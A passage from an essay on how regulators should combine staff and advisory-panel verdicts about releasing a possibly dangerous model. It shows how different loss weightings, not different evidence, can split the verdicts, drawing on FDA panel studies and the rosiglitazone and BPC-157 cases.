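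The staff and panel may also be answering different questions. Suppose both put the chance of danger at 8%, but the staff consider releasing a dangerous model 5 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the panel consider it 20 times as bad. The staff will clear the model and the panel will object, although they agree about the evidence. Applying Bayes' rule to these two verdicts would be a mistake, because the disagreement contains no information about the model. More tests might not resolve it, as in the dispute between two FDA offices over rosiglitazone.

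Newham and Midjord's estimates suggest that such differences exist within panels too. In their model, each member votes yes only if the probability that yes is the correct vote reaches that member's standard of proof. The average standard was 0.58, which corresponds to treating a wrongful approval as about 1.4 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Consumer representatives averaged 0.67, which makes a wrongful approval about twice as bad, and patient representatives averaged 0.49, which makes the two errors about equally bad.

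Some verdicts can't be used in the calculation. The votes for BPC-157 that were based on the grey market were not estimates of danger, and the 2010 vote on rosiglitazone had no majority. An official can avoid part of this problem by asking each group for a probability of danger instead of a recommendation, and using the same value of $L$ for both.
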